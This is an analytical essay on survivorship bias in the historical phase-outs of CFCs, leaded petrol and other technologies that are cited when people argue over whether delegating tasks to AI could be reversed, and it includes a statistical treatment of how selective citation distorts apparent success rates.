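# Survivorship Bias in the Historical Cases Cited for Technology Reversibility

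## The argument from past phase-outs and what it has to show

Governments have several times ended, or nearly ended, the use of a substance or machine on which whole industries relied. The usual examples are leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These cases now turn up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers warn that if people and institutions keep handing tasks and decisions to AI systems (delegation to AI, for short), they may at some point be unable to take them back. Doubters reply that societies have got out of deep dependence on a technology before.

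Phase-outs that worked are easy to remember and cite, while those that stalled or that a later government cancelled are mostly forgotten. Anyone who estimates the odds of success from the cited examples therefore commits survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed a selection as if they were all the cases. How much this error matters depends on what the doubters want their examples to prove, which in turn depends on exactly what the warning says.

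### The claim that lost influence stays lost

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the warning at length. It examines what happens if AI systems only improve step by step and take over work wherever they do it better or more cheaply, rather than the familiar scenario in which a powerful system seizes control. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, through votes, strikes and purchases, and because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers who earn wages and spend them. In the United States, labour has taken about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people protects them more than elections do, but is hard to notice because nobody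 has lived without it. AI that could replace most human labour and thought would remove the need.

Several of the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe would also make it hard to go back. A company or state that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to rivals that do not, so withdrawing alone puts it at a disadvantage. People who expect machines to take over a task stop training for it, which leaves fewer people able to resume it later. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and public persuasion, as the tobacco industry did with its own profits for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a state replaces lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI profits, it no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to grow less responsive to them, as governments that live on oil revenue tend to be. They call the possible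 outcome an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems".

They write only that the loss "could" happen, and they believe that people can still intervene today, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit gives up something of value, which gives companies and states a motive to evade it. They leave where the point of no return lies as a question for research, and they also call for historical study of similar dynamics in earlier technological transitions.

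On this account, dependence and competition make withdrawal difficult from early on, and the history of other technologies can be used to check that claim. The account also implies a later stage when the voters, officials and courts who would order a withdrawal no longer have the power to carry it out. People still ran those institutions during past phase-outs, so even a fairly chosen list of phase-outs does not test the later stage directly.

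### Who argues from precedent

Here, a technology is entrenched if it is in wide use and firms, households or states already depend on it. The reply to the warning is that some societies have given up entrenched technologies. Dependence and competitive pressure therefore do not always prevent withdrawal, and delegation to AI may also prove reversible.

Jeffrey Heninger argues from a long list of precedents in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for a research group that studies the future of AI. He wrote before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared and had another worry in view. The blogger Scott Alexander had put at over 50 per cent the chance that, without AI, people would within a century be dead or heading for ruin. Other participants in the debate thought that a lasting ban on AI progress would require something like a global police state. Heninger answers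 with a thought experiment about nuclear power. Tell someone in 1978 that the United States will build no new nuclear plants until 2023, and they might well predict a war, an economic collapse or a tyranny in between. Nothing of the kind happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three years old at the time, tightened its requirements until new plants no longer paid, and other industries carried growth. (He grants in a note that the dates are not quite fair, since builders finished one plant, begun in 1973, in 2016.)

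His further cases include geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research; vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which regulation has nearly eliminated; biological weapons; the cloning of soldiers; and the Ming dynasty's decision in the early 1400s to stop its ocean-going Treasure Fleets. He acknowledges that most technologies are never banned, that successful bans take a concerted effort, and that most of his evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years. He also reports that the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons but kept developing them.

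Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar draw the opposite conclusion from the history in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They argue that almost every foundational technology follows a "seemingly immutable law" by which it becomes cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads widely. They ask whether societies have ever consciously refused a new technology, and find a pronounced pattern of proliferation instead. They see geopolitical competition, large financial rewards and an open research culture all encouraging AI's spread. They write that containment, meaning the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps close down a technology, looks impossible at present but must become possible. Suleyman adds that he wants nothing more than to be proven wrong.

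Their evidence also has a selection problem. People call a technology foundational after it has spread, so a list of foundational technologies will include the pickaxe and the telephone but leave out the devices that nobody took up, however many there were.

Some critics reject inevitability on more general grounds. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls the inevitability argument misleading and treats it as the latest version of an old deterministic view of technology. This objection removes one reason to think that retreating from a technology is hopeless, but it doesn't show how often such retreats succeed.

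### Stopping a technology and withdrawing it

Much of this debate concerns whether anyone can halt the development of AI, which is different from withdrawing AI systems that people already use. Containment covers both, since Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, extends it to closing down technologies "at any stage of their development or deployment". The precedents in Heninger's essay for AI Impacts mostly concern development. In his leading example, American nuclear power stopped expanding but was not withdrawn. Reactors have supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity since the late 1980s, whereas in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had projected a share of 55.8 per cent by the year 2000. Cloned soldiers and geoengineering never had users. The Treasure Fleets are closer to a case of withdrawal, because they were still operating when the Ming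 court ended them.

A companion effort, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, gathers case studies in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. These are cases of restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that is not yet in wide use. A phase-out, by contrast, is a deliberate effort to end or sharply cut the use of an entrenched technology, substance or practice.

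Restraint denies people a gain they have not yet had, but a phase-out takes something away from people who have bought equipment, learned trades and arranged their days around it. Somebody then has to find them a replacement or make them do without. Heninger remarks that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can prevent proliferation, and an entrenched technology has already proliferated. His cases therefore bear fairly directly on a pause in AI research, but they are weak evidence about taking back tasks that AI systems already perform.

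A study of phase-outs should count attempts. An attempt is a dated official decision or target to phase something out, whatever happened afterwards. The date and the official act matter because they define the case by something that happened before its outcome was known. An attempt can have any of five outcomes, which the table illustrates with an invented country that decides in 2010 to end the use of a solvent by 2025.

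| Outcome | Meaning | In the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The use ended as the decision required | Nobody uses the solvent after 2025 |
| Partial | The country met the goal only for some uses or places | Paint makers have stopped, aircraft workshops have not |
| Stalled | The decision stands, but progress has ceased | 2025 passes with sales where they were in 2015 |
| Repealed | A later authority cancelled the decision | A new parliament strikes out the ban in 2018 |
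| Still under way | The data end before the outcome is known | A researcher compiles the list in 2020 |

An attempt still under way has no outcome yet, so a researcher who counts it as a success or a failure changes the result. Deciding whether a phase-out is complete or partial also takes judgement. Most people would call the phase-out of a solvent complete if only two museums' restoration workshops still used it, but not if every garage did.

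### What a list of examples can prove

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In 1943, as the story goes, American officers who had studied the holes in returning bombers asked the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University where to add armour. Abraham Wald, a statistician in the group, realised that aircraft hit in the most vulnerable places had not come back, and told the officers to armour the parts where the survivors had no holes. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds "a solid germ of truth" in this story but very little evidence for its best parts. According to We Are The Mighty, a military website, Wald devised a technical method for estimating where the lost aircraft had been hit and used it to work out how dangerous a hit to each part was, rather than giving such simple advice.

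The less tidy version of the Wald story is more useful for studying phase-outs, because in it Wald estimates the missing cases rather than simply reversing the visible pattern, as he does in the legend. Someone who distrusts a list of successful phase-outs can't conclude that phase-outs usually fail without first finding or estimating the missing attempts.

Unlisted failures hardly matter if a doubter wants to show only that a society can withdraw an entrenched technology. One case is enough, provided that the technology was entrenched, the withdrawal was deliberate, and the use really ended. Restraint does not qualify. However, a single case refutes only the claim that reversal never happens, which the other side avoids making. Suleyman and Bhaskar write "almost every", and Kulveit and colleagues write "could".

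People usually cite past phase-outs to argue that reversal is likely, or likely enough that a society can delegate now and correct its mistakes later. That argument needs a success rate, which is the number of completed attempts divided by the number of all attempts, under a stated definition and time limit. A list of ten successes gives only the numerator. The rate would be 83 per cent if governments made twelve attempts in all, but 10 per cent if they made a hundred. Heninger claims in the title of his essay for AI Impacts that one future is more likely than another, and he writes that a ban on a new and potentially dangerous technology seems "very doable". He gives no count of the bans that people tried to impose. His cases do support his more cautious claim that such bans sometimes work.

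Policy advice tends to argue instead that phase-outs succeed under certain conditions, so we should create those conditions. Heninger reasons this way about regulating AI when he points out that only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of its supply chain, which leaves few parties to coordinate. Here a list of successes misleads in a less obvious way, because a condition common among successes may be just as common among failures. Suppose that ten of fifty attempted phase-outs were completed, and that a cheap substitute was on the market in eight of those ten. If 32 of the 40 attempts that fell short also had a cheap substitute, then the success rate was 20 per cent both with a substitute (8 of 40) and without one (2 of 10). Even if the two rates had differed, the substitute might not have caused the successes, since governments may have tried harder where one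 was available.

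## The successes usually cited: CFCs and leaded petrol

CFCs and leaded petrol are the strongest precedents that doubters have. Asbestos, the supersonic airliner Concorde and national nuclear phase-outs also come up often. In *Phase-out*, Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 publications and found that scholars strongly favoured well-known cases. But the phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol were genuine, and governments completed both for nearly every purpose. How long they took, and whether they are quite finished, depends on the start and end points one chooses.

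### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, and his colleagues developed CFCs in 1928 as a nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerant, and sales began around 1930. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them. The chlorine this releases destroys ozone, which shields the ground from most of that light.

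In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Taken by itself, this was a fast success. The ban came four years after the warning, and it helped that other propellants were cheap and already on sale. But American manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and solvents. World production dipped after the mid-1970s and was climbing again by the mid-1980s. A researcher would have to classify "CFCs in American spray cans" as completed and "CFCs in the United States" as partial.

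DuPont, the largest producer, spent those years arguing that the science did not justify further controls. In 1986, a year before governments adopted a treaty, it began to support international limits. In March 1988, six months after the treaty, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Observers disagree about its motives. The evidence had become much stronger, particularly after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. A worldwide limit would also create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell.

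Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. At first it required only a 50 per cent cut in five CFCs and a freeze on three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. At a meeting in London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and they later brought the deadline forward to 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries had until 2010. People now judge the Protocol against a much tougher goal than its original one. Anyone who had checked only the 1987 target would have recorded a success long before production stopped.

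Countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. That is roughly 1.8 million tonnes after weighting each gas by the ozone it can destroy. Most of the rest are hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as a stopgap. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, also reports that the rise in concentrations of the main CFCs in the air has slowed and reversed over the past three decades.

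Factories still make CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists 179,037 tonnes from six parties to the treaty in 2024, nearly all of it feedstock, meaning raw material that chemical plants turn entirely into other substances. The Protocol defines production as the amount made minus the amounts destroyed and used as feedstock, so CFC production has ended only under the treaty's definition. Excluding feedstock is reasonable, since gas that a plant converts into something else cannot reach the ozone layer unless it leaks first.

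Some producers also cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team found evidence that factories in parts of China were still using it. NOAA attributes the unexpectedly slow decline of CFC-11 in the air to unreported production. Emissions then fell again, but the Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, noted that they had not yet reached the level expected of a complete phase-out. It also cited an estimate that the episode had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the foam in buildings and products. The Protocol does not cover such stocks, which leak slowly. A researcher recording the outcome in 2017 would have wrongly classed the phase-out as completed.

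Many makers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases do not deplete ozone, but many of them trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) explains that they called this a "phase-down" because limited use can continue. India, for example, must freeze its production and consumption in 2028 and reach an 85 per cent cut in 2047. By late 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Checking compliance is again a problem. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and those that scientists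 infer from the atmosphere. Governments have very nearly achieved the aim of getting rid of CFCs, but they are at least two decades away from making cooling harmless to the atmosphere.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley also developed leaded petrol. In the early 1920s he found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knocking, the uncontrolled burning of fuel that can damage an engine. Peter Newman's chapter in Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues' *Technologies in Decline* (2023) dates the additive's first use to 1921, while the UN Environment Programme gives 1922 in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) and 1923 in another article. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

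Newman points out that experts recognised the danger of lead in petrol in the 1920s, half a century before the first national restriction he records. In 1972 the American government required that unleaded petrol be available. Research in the 1970s linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ and poorer attention, but the decisive push came from engineers, because car makers needed catalytic converters to deal with smog and lead ruins the catalyst.

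Japan was the first country to finish phasing out leaded petrol, in 1986. Australia required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1985 and new cars to have catalytic converters from 1986, but did not end leaded sales until 1 January 2002 because older cars stayed on the road. Newman blames much of the delay on industry. In 1995 Octel, which made the additive, distributed brochures warning that unleaded petrol was only for cars with converters. He also describes publicly acknowledged bribery in some low-income countries and industry-funded research that obscured the science. Newman writes as an advocate who campaigned against leaded petrol, but his account of the brochures is specific and gives a date. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies profiting from automation will lobby in the same way. The lobbying for leaded petrol delayed the phase-out by years but did not stop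 it.

When a UN-led partnership began its campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, 117 countries still used the fuel. The partnership offered technical help, publicised the health damage and supported investment in refineries, and sub-Saharan Africa had switched to unleaded by 2006. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that most of the Asia-Pacific region followed by 2007. The last few countries took another fourteen years. Algeria's energy ministry announced its decision to end sales in June 2021 and expected them to continue until December, but stocks ran out in July.

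Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel. In the United States, about 175,000 active aircraft used some 180 million gallons of it in 2023, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). Congress wants it phased out by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Most low-performance engines can use existing unleaded grades, but high-performance engines need more octane, and the FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement, meeting the same specification as the leaded fuel, is not feasible. Three candidate fuels are at various stages of approval. The FAA does not yet know what they will cost aircraft owners or whether pilots can mix them, and it expects to finish the current phase of testing in late 2027.

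Attempts to phase out leaded aviation fuel sooner have failed. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) notes that bills to ban it early did not pass in New Mexico or Washington state. EAGLE, a joint initiative of the FAA and the industry, records that in June 2025 a judge rejected an effort to mandate unleaded sales in California. Federal law also stops airports from restricting leaded fuel before the deadline unless a suitable replacement becomes available first. Under the categories used here, the end of leaded petrol is completed for road vehicles and still under way for American aircraft.

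### How long the retreats took

The table gives the length of each retreat from several starting points. The end date for CFCs is 2010, the final treaty deadline, despite later cheating. The end date for leaded petrol is 2021, when it was last sold for road vehicles.

| Starting point | CFCs | Years to 2010 | Leaded road petrol | Years to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | About 1930 | About 80 | 1921 to 1923 | 98 to 100 |
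| First warning | 1974 | 36 | 1920s | More than 90 |
| First national restriction | 1978, American spray cans | 32 | 1972, American rule on unleaded supply | 49 |
| First worldwide effort | 1987, binding treaty | 23 | 2002, voluntary UN campaign | 19 |

The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol took about equally long from the first worldwide effort to end each one, but counting from the first warning, leaded petrol took well over twice as long as CFCs. Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol about a month after announcing that it would.

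A success rate based on attempts starts counting when an attempt begins, so it leaves out the fifty years in which experts knew leaded petrol was dangerous and governments left it on sale. Counting from the warning is a better way to judge whether a society will respond to a harm in time, and by that measure leaded petrol is a rather discouraging example.

The choice of time limit changes the result just as much. Developed countries completed their CFC phase-out within ten years of 1987, but the world as a whole did not. Australia ended leaded petrol sixteen and a half years after it first required unleaded pumps, so it counts as a success under a twenty-year limit but not a ten-year one. If the limit is a century from the first warning, both phase-outs succeed, except for aviation fuel, but a limit that long would reassure few people worried about an entrenched technology.

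The date also depends on what counts as "prohibited". UNEP writes that most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, which seems inconsistent with Newman's account that the first country finished phasing it out in 1986. The most likely explanation is that UNEP is counting rules for new cars, under which older cars could keep using leaded fuel for years.

Whether the unit is the country or the world matters most when counting successes. Leaded road petrol is one completed phase-out worldwide, but counting by country gives 117 from those that still used it in 2002, enough to outnumber a long list of failures elsewhere. These are not 117 independent pieces of evidence, because the same campaign helped most of those countries and many of their cars came from the same few exporting countries.

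### Why these cases are unlikely to be typical

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which brought in only a small part of their revenue. Very few firms made the lead additive, and today only one supplies the American market. Governments therefore had few producers to persuade or police, and the CFC producers could survive losing that revenue.

Both substances had a narrow function inside a larger product. Lead raised the octane of petrol. CFCs had several uses, but in each the gas served one physical purpose, such as carrying heat or expanding foam. Engineers could replace the ingredient without changing the product much, so people could keep using their cars and refrigerators.

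Scientists could also measure the harm and trace it to its source. They found lead in teeth and in Greenland ice, where by 1980 it had reached 200 times its pre-industrial level, and they can detect CFCs in the air far from any factory. These measurements helped persuade governments, and later exposed the illegal CFC-11 that official production reports had missed. Where a technology leaves no such trace, governments have to rely on what users and producers choose to tell them.

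Having few producers, a narrow function and measurable harm may well have made CFCs and leaded petrol easier to phase out, but these features do not guarantee success. Leaded aviation fuel has all three. It depends on one supplier of the additive, the lead is there to raise octane, and the US Environmental Protection Agency formally found in 2023 that the emissions endanger public health. Aircraft still burn it, although Congress first called for a move to unleaded fuel in 2012. The most obvious difference from road petrol is the lack of a substitute that works in the whole existing fleet, but strict certification rules for aircraft also slow the change.

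In both cases, people gave up a chemical but kept the activity it was used for. Neither case shows how a society fares when it has to cut back on the activity, or when nobody sells an acceptable replacement.

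## How attempts disappear between the event and the argument

CFCs and leaded petrol each have a UN body that publishes an account of how they were phased out, but most phase-outs don't. Before an attempt can become an example in an argument about AI, a government has to decide on it, someone has to record how it went, and usually a researcher has to study it. People then have to remember it, and a writer has to choose it over the others that come to mind. Attempts drop out at every stage. The examples that remain make phase-outs look easier than they are if failures drop out faster than successes, and harder if successes drop out faster.

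### How far selection can distort a success rate

Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that writers cite a successful attempt, and b the chance that they cite an unsuccessful one. The share of successes among the cited cases is then

share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The numerator is the fraction of all attempts that succeeded and that writers cite. The denominator is the fraction of all attempts that writers cite, whether they succeeded or failed.

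Suppose that 20 per cent of attempts succeed, and that writers cite half of the successes but only 5 per cent of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, they cite 10 of the 20 successes and 4 of the 80 failures, so a reader sees a success rate of 71 per cent. If writers instead cite 5 per cent of the successes and half of the failures, the reader sees one success and 40 failures, a rate of 2.4 per cent, although the true rate is still 20 per cent.

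The effect is easier to see with odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The true odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and selection multiplies them by a/b. When writers favour successes tenfold, the odds become 2.5, or ten successes to four failures, which is a success rate of 71 per cent. Only the ratio of a to b matters. Writers could ignore 99 per cent of all attempts without distorting the rate, as long as they ignored successes and failures equally. A longer list is no more accurate if its compiler favours successes just as strongly. A reader who sees 71 per cent cannot work back to the true rate without some estimate of a/b, a problem discussed in the later section on incomplete lists.

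Small biases at several stages can combine into a large overall bias. The next table follows 1,000 hypothetical attempts, 200 of them successful, from the decision to the argument.

| Stage | Successes left | Failures left | Successes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Recorded | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Studied | 150 | 240 | 38% |
| Remembered | 120 | 80 | 60% |
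| Cited | 100 | 40 | 71% |

A success is at most 2.4 times as likely as a failure to get through any one step, but these advantages multiply, so it is ten times as likely to get through all four. Someone who checked only one step might find a mild bias and reasonably think it unimportant. If some steps favor successes and others favor failures, the biases partly cancel.

The formula assumes that writers describe each case correctly once they cite it, but they may also present a partial success as a complete one. Anyone who writes that the United States "banned CFCs in 1978" has done this, because the ban covered only spray cans.

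### Decided and recorded

Governments tend to attempt phase-outs where conditions favour them. Trencher and colleagues report that governments are most likely to announce an end to petrol cars when they expect their own car industry to gain from electrification. Coal phase-out policies tend to appear where electricity markets are liberalised, carbon has a price and the public is pressing for action. In countries with coal mines or state-owned power markets, vested interests are more likely to defeat an attempt. Where a country depends on a technology so heavily that no minister proposes phasing it out, there is no attempt to count.

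A perfect list of attempts would therefore still overrepresent the easier cases. The list could still show how often official attempts succeed, but that rate could mislead somebody who uses it to predict what would happen with a technology that governments have so far been unwilling to try to reverse. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because politicians risk very little by announcing targets thirty years away, and promises made that easily add to the failures. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

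Once a government has decided to phase out a technology, the outcome affects how easily the attempt can be documented. A completed phase-out has an end date, such as July 2021, when Algeria's stocks of leaded petrol ran out. A repeal also has a date, because a parliament has to vote or a minister has to sign something. But no dated event marks a stalled attempt. Somebody has to go back to an old deadline and check whether sales have fallen, and the ministry that missed the deadline has little reason to help. Records of failures therefore probably miss stalled attempts more often than repealed ones.

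Turnheim and Sovacool (2020), in *Exploring the role of failure in socio-technical transitions research*, distinguish accounts that treat failure as a discrete event, a fault in a system, or a process. A stall fits the process account best, and a catalogue built from dated events will tend to miss it.

Language and geography narrow the record further. Trencher and colleagues searched only for English-language articles and reviews in one database, Scopus, which returned 1,099 items, compared with 892 for the same search in a rival database. Over the past two decades, Europe has featured in 30 to 40 per cent of each year's papers, while Africa, South America and the developing countries of Asia outside China have received much less attention. Trencher and colleagues suggest that domestic phase-outs may be rarer in these regions, since some of the countries are still building what Europe and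 North America are retiring. It is unclear whether this gap makes success rates look higher or lower than they are. Poorer countries may have fewer officials to enforce a ban, but sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol within four years of the start of the UN-led campaign.

The choice of search terms also affects which attempts are counted. Trencher and colleagues searched for "phase-out" and its variants but deliberately left out related terms such as "ban" and "phase-down" to keep the concept consistent, a choice whose drawback they acknowledge. They also excluded phase-outs undertaken for reasons of health, public finance or national security with no environmental aim, which would remove most tobacco policy. An attempt can even drop out of such a record when its name changes, because if a government softens its phase-out into a phase-down, later papers about it may no longer match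 the search.

### Studied

Trencher and colleagues identified more than 120 distinct phase-out targets, including dark-coloured roofs, battery cages for hens and the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Their data can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they did not code outcomes. For each paper they recorded what the phase-out was aimed at, the motive for it, the industries affected, the policy instruments and the region. They worked mainly from titles, abstracts and keywords, and turned to the full text where the wording was ambiguous, so a failure mentioned only in the body of a paper would usually not have affected the data.

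The 120 targets are not a count of attempts. Some are only proposals. Researchers had called for an end to kerosene in air transport and to the insecticide malathion, for example, but no government policy had followed. Other targets each cover many attempts. Leaded petrol is one target, but it was still on sale in 117 countries in 2002. Trencher and colleagues analysed the scientific discussion, and they say that an equally broad analysis of actual cases would be a useful complement. Their finding that scholars prefer well-known cases is good evidence that attention is uneven, but it does not establish that the well-known cases are mostly successes.

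Events seem to drive scholarly attention. The number of papers on nuclear phase-outs rose for about a decade from 1998, as scholars examined programmes and debates that had followed the Chernobyl accident, and rose much more steeply after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Interest in ozone-depleting substances has lasted because governments keep amending the Montreal Protocol, which gives scholars something new to write about. Research on fossil fuels surged after the Paris climate agreement of 2015 and the launch in 2017 of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments and others committed to ending coal power. A phase-out that gradually stalls produces no such event, so it tends to get less attention than a success or a conspicuous failure.

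The literature favours unfinished attempts most of all. Of the 870 papers, 230 appeared in 2020 and 2021, and 56 per cent of those discuss phase-outs as a way to cut carbon emissions. Many climate targets then had deadlines decades away. A large part of the recent literature therefore covers attempts that had no outcome yet, so the volume of research is a misleading sign of progress.

Scholars study failures as well as successes. Trencher and colleagues cite work on the stalled phase-out of methyl bromide, an agricultural fungicide that depletes ozone, on mercury pesticides that stayed in use in Australia, and on slow progress with coal around Guangdong and Hong Kong. They also cite several studies in which the nuclear, fossil-fuel, farm-chemical and vehicle industries delayed, weakened or derailed a phase-out, though they consider political resistance under-researched. Methyl bromide falls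 under the same treaty as CFCs, and scholars know about it, but people rarely mention it alongside CFCs when they want an example of a society giving something up. At least in this case, the attempt drops out of the argument after the research stage.

Some complaints about scholarly bias need careful reading, because "success" means different things in different fields. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Coopersmith argues that academic disciplines, especially history, have concentrated on technologies that worked. His examples of failure include a firm that collapses while promoting an invention and a machine that arrives late and performs badly. When a phase-out fails, however, the technology survives, so a history of successful technologies will include it and leave out the technology that people abandoned. His complaint therefore suggests that history loses some of the cases a doubter would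 like to cite.

Turnheim and Sovacool address the matter more directly by asking whether researchers who study large technological transitions are biased against failure. They sort the biases into four kinds: selection, cognitive, interpretive and prescription. The list is useful because it extends the problem beyond the choice of cases to how researchers interpret them and what they recommend. Koretsky and Stegmaier argue instead that social studies of technology have examined the rise of technologies and should now examine their fall. If scholars neglect decline in general, they neglect completed and stalled phase-outs alike, which by the formula reduces the number of cases without introducing bias.

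### Remembered and cited

AI Impacts' collection of cases shows these later stages at work. AI Impacts says its researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work on related topics, then "choose a promising potential example" and investigate it. These methods can only find cases that people remember or that somebody has studied.

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, was last revised in October 2023. Its main part contains three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven that the researchers consider plausible but have not investigated. The eleven include airships, nanotechnology, recreational drugs, human genetic engineering and CFCs, although CFCs were an entrenched technology and so belong with phase-outs. All fourteen are on the list because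 somebody seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not, so the list excludes cases in which people considered holding back and then went ahead.

The wording of the entries shows the selection. Genetically modified crops and fracking are listed as cases "in some countries", weapons as cases "in some countries and at some times", and the entry for nuclear power names "some countries" as the actors. Each qualifier excludes the places where the technology went ahead. The list includes Italy's refusal of nuclear power and omits France's decision to build reactors, though both governments faced much the same temptation. A researcher who counted each technology in each country as one case, and included every country, could calculate how often countries refused.

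This is reasonable given AI Impacts' aim. It wants to know when ethical concerns or risks to other people can outweigh a large incentive, so it begins with cases where that seems to have happened. Its researchers are also open about how strong the cases are. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the potential benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but nobody in particular would have collected it. Faster vaccine trials might have saved lives, but Pfizer and Moderna would not obviously have earned more. The writer considers uncertainty over who stood to gain the best reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. The essay also counts at least 60 deliberate-infection trials between 1970 and 2018, so restraint in that field was partial at most.

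A citation also has to persuade, and vivid events do that best. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of deliberate-infection trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. AI Impacts offers two compatible explanations. The events may have changed the course of the technologies, or people who object for other reasons may find them convenient. The events get cited in either case. Because writers choose cases that persuade, a and b, and therefore a/b, depend on the writer's purpose. A campaigner for stronger climate policy will cite coal as a failure, while someone who wants to calm fears about AI will cite CFCs.

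A writer who chooses cases for their resemblance to AI can still let the outcome influence his choice. Suppose he wants to know whether protest could restrain AI. He looks for technologies with strong commercial or military backing, opponents who feared large-scale harm, and an organised protest movement, and settles on six: geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops. None of these criteria depends on the outcome, and the list includes fossil fuels, which have not been phased out. But if he also requires that protest may have made a difference, he is selecting partly on the outcome. He can do the same less obviously by choosing episodes within a case. For nuclear weapons, he could pick Sweden, which gave up its programme in 1968, or Pakistan, which tested a bomb in 1998.

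### The argument that restraint is undercounted

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that memory is biased in the opposite direction. He thinks people underestimate how often states have held back from a promising technology, because new weapons and broken arms treaties are more memorable than weapons nobody built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Few people would name any of these if asked for examples of restraint.

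He adds that his survey may be an underestimate, since it covers only publicly documented cases and officials may have considered other technologies and dropped them in secret. His later essay *Technically Lost* uses the phrase "the Great Sieve" for everything that decides which practices and objects survive from the past, from wars to lack of interest. Block printing was a sophisticated industry in the Middle East from the ninth century to the fourteenth, but later generations forgot it so completely that scholars rediscovered it only recently. The essay also cites a 2011 claim by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that no technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. Readers proposed counterexamples, such as eight-track tape players, and each turned out to survive somewhere. But readers could only propose technologies they had heard of, which excluded any that had vanished without trace.

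Maas also describes how a case can remain in the record but no longer count as restraint. When a state gives up a technology because of its risks or cost, later observers may decide that the technology would never have worked and that the state would have pursued it if it had been workable. This is a serious concern because an abandoned project's problems are often left unsolved, so almost any such project looks unpromising afterwards.

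The same kind of misreading can also inflate the count. He cites electric cars as an example of delay. They were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and he says they declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries of the time stored too little energy for long journeys. If so, electric cars declined for commercial reasons and were not restrained. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he accepts that motives are hard to untangle and that some projects ended because people thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He attributes restraint to real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure only "in a few cases".

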